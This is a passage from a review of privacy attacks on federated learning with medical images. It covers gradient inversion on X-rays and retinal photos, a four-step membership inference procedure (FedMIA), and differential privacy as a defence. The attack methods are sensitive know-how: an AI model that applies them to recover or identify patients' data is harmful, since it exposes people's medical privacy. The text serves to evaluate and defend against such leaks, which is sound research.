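Fan and colleagues simulated 100 clients and attacked at six points between the start of training and round 10,000. The network was a ResNet-10 that had already learned from ImageNet. These are the PSNR values, in decibels, for clients that took one step:

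| Images | Size | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 23.06 | 21.33 | 19.83 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 20.07 | 19.07 | 19.01 |
| Skin lesions | 224 × 224 | 23.35 | 22.47 | 22.16 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 224 × 224 | 18.40 | 17.73 | 16.06 |

On CIFAR-10 with a batch of 16, the three older attacks they tested scored between 9.9 and 11.3.

The tissue images were the hardest to recover, so Fan and colleagues used them to test local steps, with batches of 16:

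| Local steps | Images behind the update | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 18.40 dB |
| 2 | 32 | 16.74 dB |
| 4 | 64 | 15.57 dB |
| 8 | 128 | 14.34 dB |
| 12 | 192 | 13.55 dB |

Each of these clients held 200 images, so twelve steps are roughly one epoch. At that setting, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of the reconstructions strongly overlapped with the original in content, compared with 0.35% for an older attack that uses an image generator.

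Training for a whole epoch therefore reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. But the clients' step size was only 0.0001. As in the one-weight example, such small steps keep the weights nearly constant, so the server's approximation stays accurate. Most of the decline probably came from the growing number of images, as Fan and colleagues also explain. Clients that take larger steps might be harder to attack.

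The scores may also overstate the attack's success. Fan and colleagues compared each original with the most similar reconstruction, and among 192 reconstructions of similar-looking tissue, some will resemble an original by chance. The volunteers judged whether the content overlapped, not whether the picture identified a particular sample. The eight factors in Fan and colleagues' test protocol also do not include whether batch normalisation used training or inference mode, which Valadi and colleagues found can decide whether an attack succeeds.

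FedLeak's performance dropped sharply when secure aggregation let the server see only the sum of two clients' updates, and it recovered nothing useful from the sum of three. The three clients had 576 images in total, with about 87 million pixel values, almost 18 times the number of weights in the network.

To reduce the overhead of encryption, Fan and colleagues suggest that clients encrypt only the largest 80% of the gradient entries, because FedLeak recovered very little from the smallest 20%. That would be risky without tests of other attacks, because in Lu and colleagues' experiments on vision transformers, less than 0.1% of the entries determined whether the search found the right image.

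The two groups disagree partly because they studied different clients. The largest clients in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' study held 512 images and took 64 or 128 steps per round, far more than the 12 steps in FedLeak's hardest test. FedLeak shows that a client doing a moderate amount of training can leak, but not that a hospital with thousands of images and hundreds of steps per round would.

### X-rays and retinas

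Medical images are a demanding test because they are large and even a partial leak can do harm. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022) simulated 36 institutions that trained a classifier on chest X-rays. Some held hundreds or thousands of images, while others held only one or two, like a small clinic that contributes data as it arrives. The network took the X-rays as single-channel images of 224 by 224 pixels.

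They attacked two networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, with the method of Geiping and colleagues. Against a client with a single image, the outcome depended on which layers the client trained:

| Layers trained | ResNet50, PSNR | DenseNet121, PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.73 dB | 8.16 dB |
| All except batch normalisation | 12.29 dB | 10.98 dB |
| Final layer only | 8.50 dB | 8.07 dB |

Useful features of the X-ray appeared only when the client froze the batch normalisation layers. Clients have good reason to freeze them, because differential privacy requires accounting for each image's influence, and active batch normalisation makes this hard by mixing the images in a batch. But a team that freezes these layers and never adds the privacy noise makes the attack easier.

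The attack worked better after four rounds of training than in the first round. The PSNR rose to 18.42 decibels on ResNet50 but only to 11.7 on DenseNet121. This contradicts Du and colleagues, who saw a decline as networks learned. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet but began with a new final layer, which may be part of the reason. The result comes from one client and three runs per network, and the ResNet50 scores varied by more than 5 decibels.

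With batches of ten, the average PSNR fell to about 9 on ResNet50 and 8 on DenseNet121, but Ziegler and colleagues could still recognise at least one X-ray in every batch. The average is therefore a poor measure of the risk to the patient whose X-ray is reconstructed best.

They also tested whether the reconstructions revealed personal details. They trained one network to estimate a patient's sex from an X-ray and another to estimate age, then applied both to reconstructions of 35 images. They scored the sex predictions by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.71 on the original X-rays, 0.69 on reconstructions from ResNet50 and 0.56 on those from DenseNet121. These figures are imprecise with so few images, but they suggest that a blurred X-ray can reveal a patient's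 sex almost as well as the original.

Retinal photographs provide stronger evidence that reconstructions can identify people, because the pattern of blood vessels differs from person to person. Nielsen, Wilms and Forkert (2025), in *A novel gradient inversion attack framework to investigate privacy vulnerabilities*, attacked three networks that estimate age from such photographs: ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. They trained another network on public retinal images to improve the reconstructions. For all three attacked networks, the reconstructed vessels alone were enough to identify over 92% of the people in the training set.

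Most of the identifying vessel pattern must have come from the client's update. A network that improves reconstructions could add false vessels, as other generative attacks add false detail, but false vessels would not match the right person so often. To identify the person by name, an attacker would also need a retinal photograph of a known person to compare with the reconstruction.

### Is high resolution a defence?

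A gradient reconstruction attack has to recover an image only at the resolution the network receives, not at the scanner's original resolution. Hospitals often shrink images before training, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Raggio and colleagues resampled each brain scan to 256 by 256 by 256 points, or nearly 17 million values, but trained on single slices, so an attacker targeting one slice would have to recover only 65,536 values.

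Shrinking an image removes fine detail before the gradient is computed, so no attack can recover that detail from the update alone. This could protect small print, such as a patient's name in the corner of an X-ray. But it also leaves the attacker fewer unknowns to solve for, and the smaller image may still be enough to identify someone or reveal their sex.

Keeping images large doesn't reliably stop attacks. In FedLeak's results, skin lesion images at 224 by 224 pixels scored higher on PSNR than CIFAR-10 photographs at 32 by 32. This shows that content can matter more than size, but not that large images are easier to recover, because smooth images tend to score well on PSNR. Wang and colleagues' diffusion attack also produced realistic chest X-rays at 224 by 224 pixels, though some of their detail may be invented.

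A hospital that relies on high image resolution to prevent reconstruction is assuming that attacks won't improve, but the 64 by 64 pixel limit of 2019 lasted only a year.

### Leaks that need no reconstruction

An attacker may only want to know whether a certain patient's scan was in the training data. If every patient in a study has brain cancer, confirming that a patient's scan was included reveals the diagnosis. This attack, called membership inference, worked very well on the system of Raggio and colleagues, where gradient inversion recovered only rough outlines.

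The attacker already has a scan and wants to know which hospital, if any, trained on it. The attack, called FedMIA, proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient that the scan would produce on the current shared model.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between this gradient and the update from each hospital.
3. Use the similarities for the other hospitals to estimate the range of scores to expect if the target hospital did not use the scan.
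4. If the target hospital's score is far above that range, conclude that it did.

The attack doesn't have to recover any pixels, so image size doesn't hinder it as it does a reconstruction search. Raggio and colleagues tested it across four hospitals and measured AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. They gave the attacker the original MRI and CT scans, so these results are a best case for the attack. The hospitals' scanners also differed, so some of the success may come from recognising a hospital's images rather than an individual patient's.

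Secure aggregation removes the separate updates that step 2 needs. With it, the AUC fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54, while the synthetic CT scans were about as accurate as before. Raggio and colleagues describe these values as close to random, which is true of all but the first. An AUC of 0.23 is so far below chance that an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.77. The low value may be due to chance, since that hospital had only 15 patients, but it needs an explanation before anyone treats it as proof of safety.

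These AUC values measure how well an attack can tell whether a particular hospital used a scan. The server can still compare a scan with the sum of all updates to try to determine whether any hospital used it, but measuring how well that works would need a separate test.

The review *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* lists other things an attacker might infer without recovering an image, including disease labels, demographic details and which institution the data came from. It recommends assessing each threat separately.

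Wilson's thesis, *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data*, shows that an honest-but-curious client, not only the server, can reconstruct other clients' images. Every client receives the shared model in each round, and the difference between two successive models reveals the combined update. Secure aggregation doesn't hide the combined update, because it is designed to deliver the correct sum.

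### What differential privacy guarantees

A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work under one set of conditions. Ziegler and colleagues note of their own results that small changes to an attack may make it succeed in settings that seemed safe. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits what any attack, including one not yet invented, can learn about a single training example.

The definition compares two datasets, *x* and *y*, that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes *S*,

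Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is small, the outcome is almost equally likely whether or not a patient's image was in the data, so the outcome can't reveal much about that image. The term δ allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. Processing the outcome further can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again.

Clients usually achieve this with DP-SGD, a modified form of training. The client computes a separate gradient for each image and scales any gradient longer than a fixed limit down to that limit. It then adds random noise in proportion to the limit. The scaling bounds how much one image can change the update, and therefore how much noise is needed to hide it. Adding noise without this bound, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues did in their simpler defence, may stop an attack but doesn't by itself provide the guarantee.

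The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's image was in the training data. Ignoring δ, the outcome can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1, 99.8% for ε = 6 and 99.995% for ε = 10. At the two larger values, the formal guarantee rules out very little.

Ziegler and colleagues measured what this protection costs. They report how well each network detected abnormal X-rays, as an AUC:

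| Privacy budget | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| ε = 10 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| ε = 6 | 0.937 | 0.764 |
| ε = 3 | 0.854 | 0.711 |
| ε = 1 | 0.800 | 0.622 |

At every budget in the table, the reconstructions showed nothing of the X-ray. At ε = 10, the network that estimated patients' sex did no better than guessing. So the noise stopped this attack even where the formal guarantee was far from strong. With DenseNet121 and ε = 6, accuracy did not fall on average, but the AUC fell by about 0.03 at the hospitals with the most adult X-rays. Ziegler and colleagues warn that patients from small or under-represented groups may lose more accuracy.

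Other attacks recover more from noisy updates. Nielsen and colleagues extracted substantial information from retinal images even when clients used differential privacy. Fan and colleagues combined differential privacy with another defence and recovered some content when ε was 1,000 or more, but nothing useful at 100 or below. Their noise formula doesn't include the number of training steps, so their ε can't be compared with Ziegler and colleagues', who tracked the total ε over up to ten rounds.

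Several groups are trying to reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which each client first attacks its own images, then adds more noise for those that the attack recovers best. On COVID-19 images with ε = 1, the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.59, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for two existing methods, but this is still too low for a useful diagnosis. The method also adds less noise for images that the client's attack fails to recover, even if a better attack could recover them.
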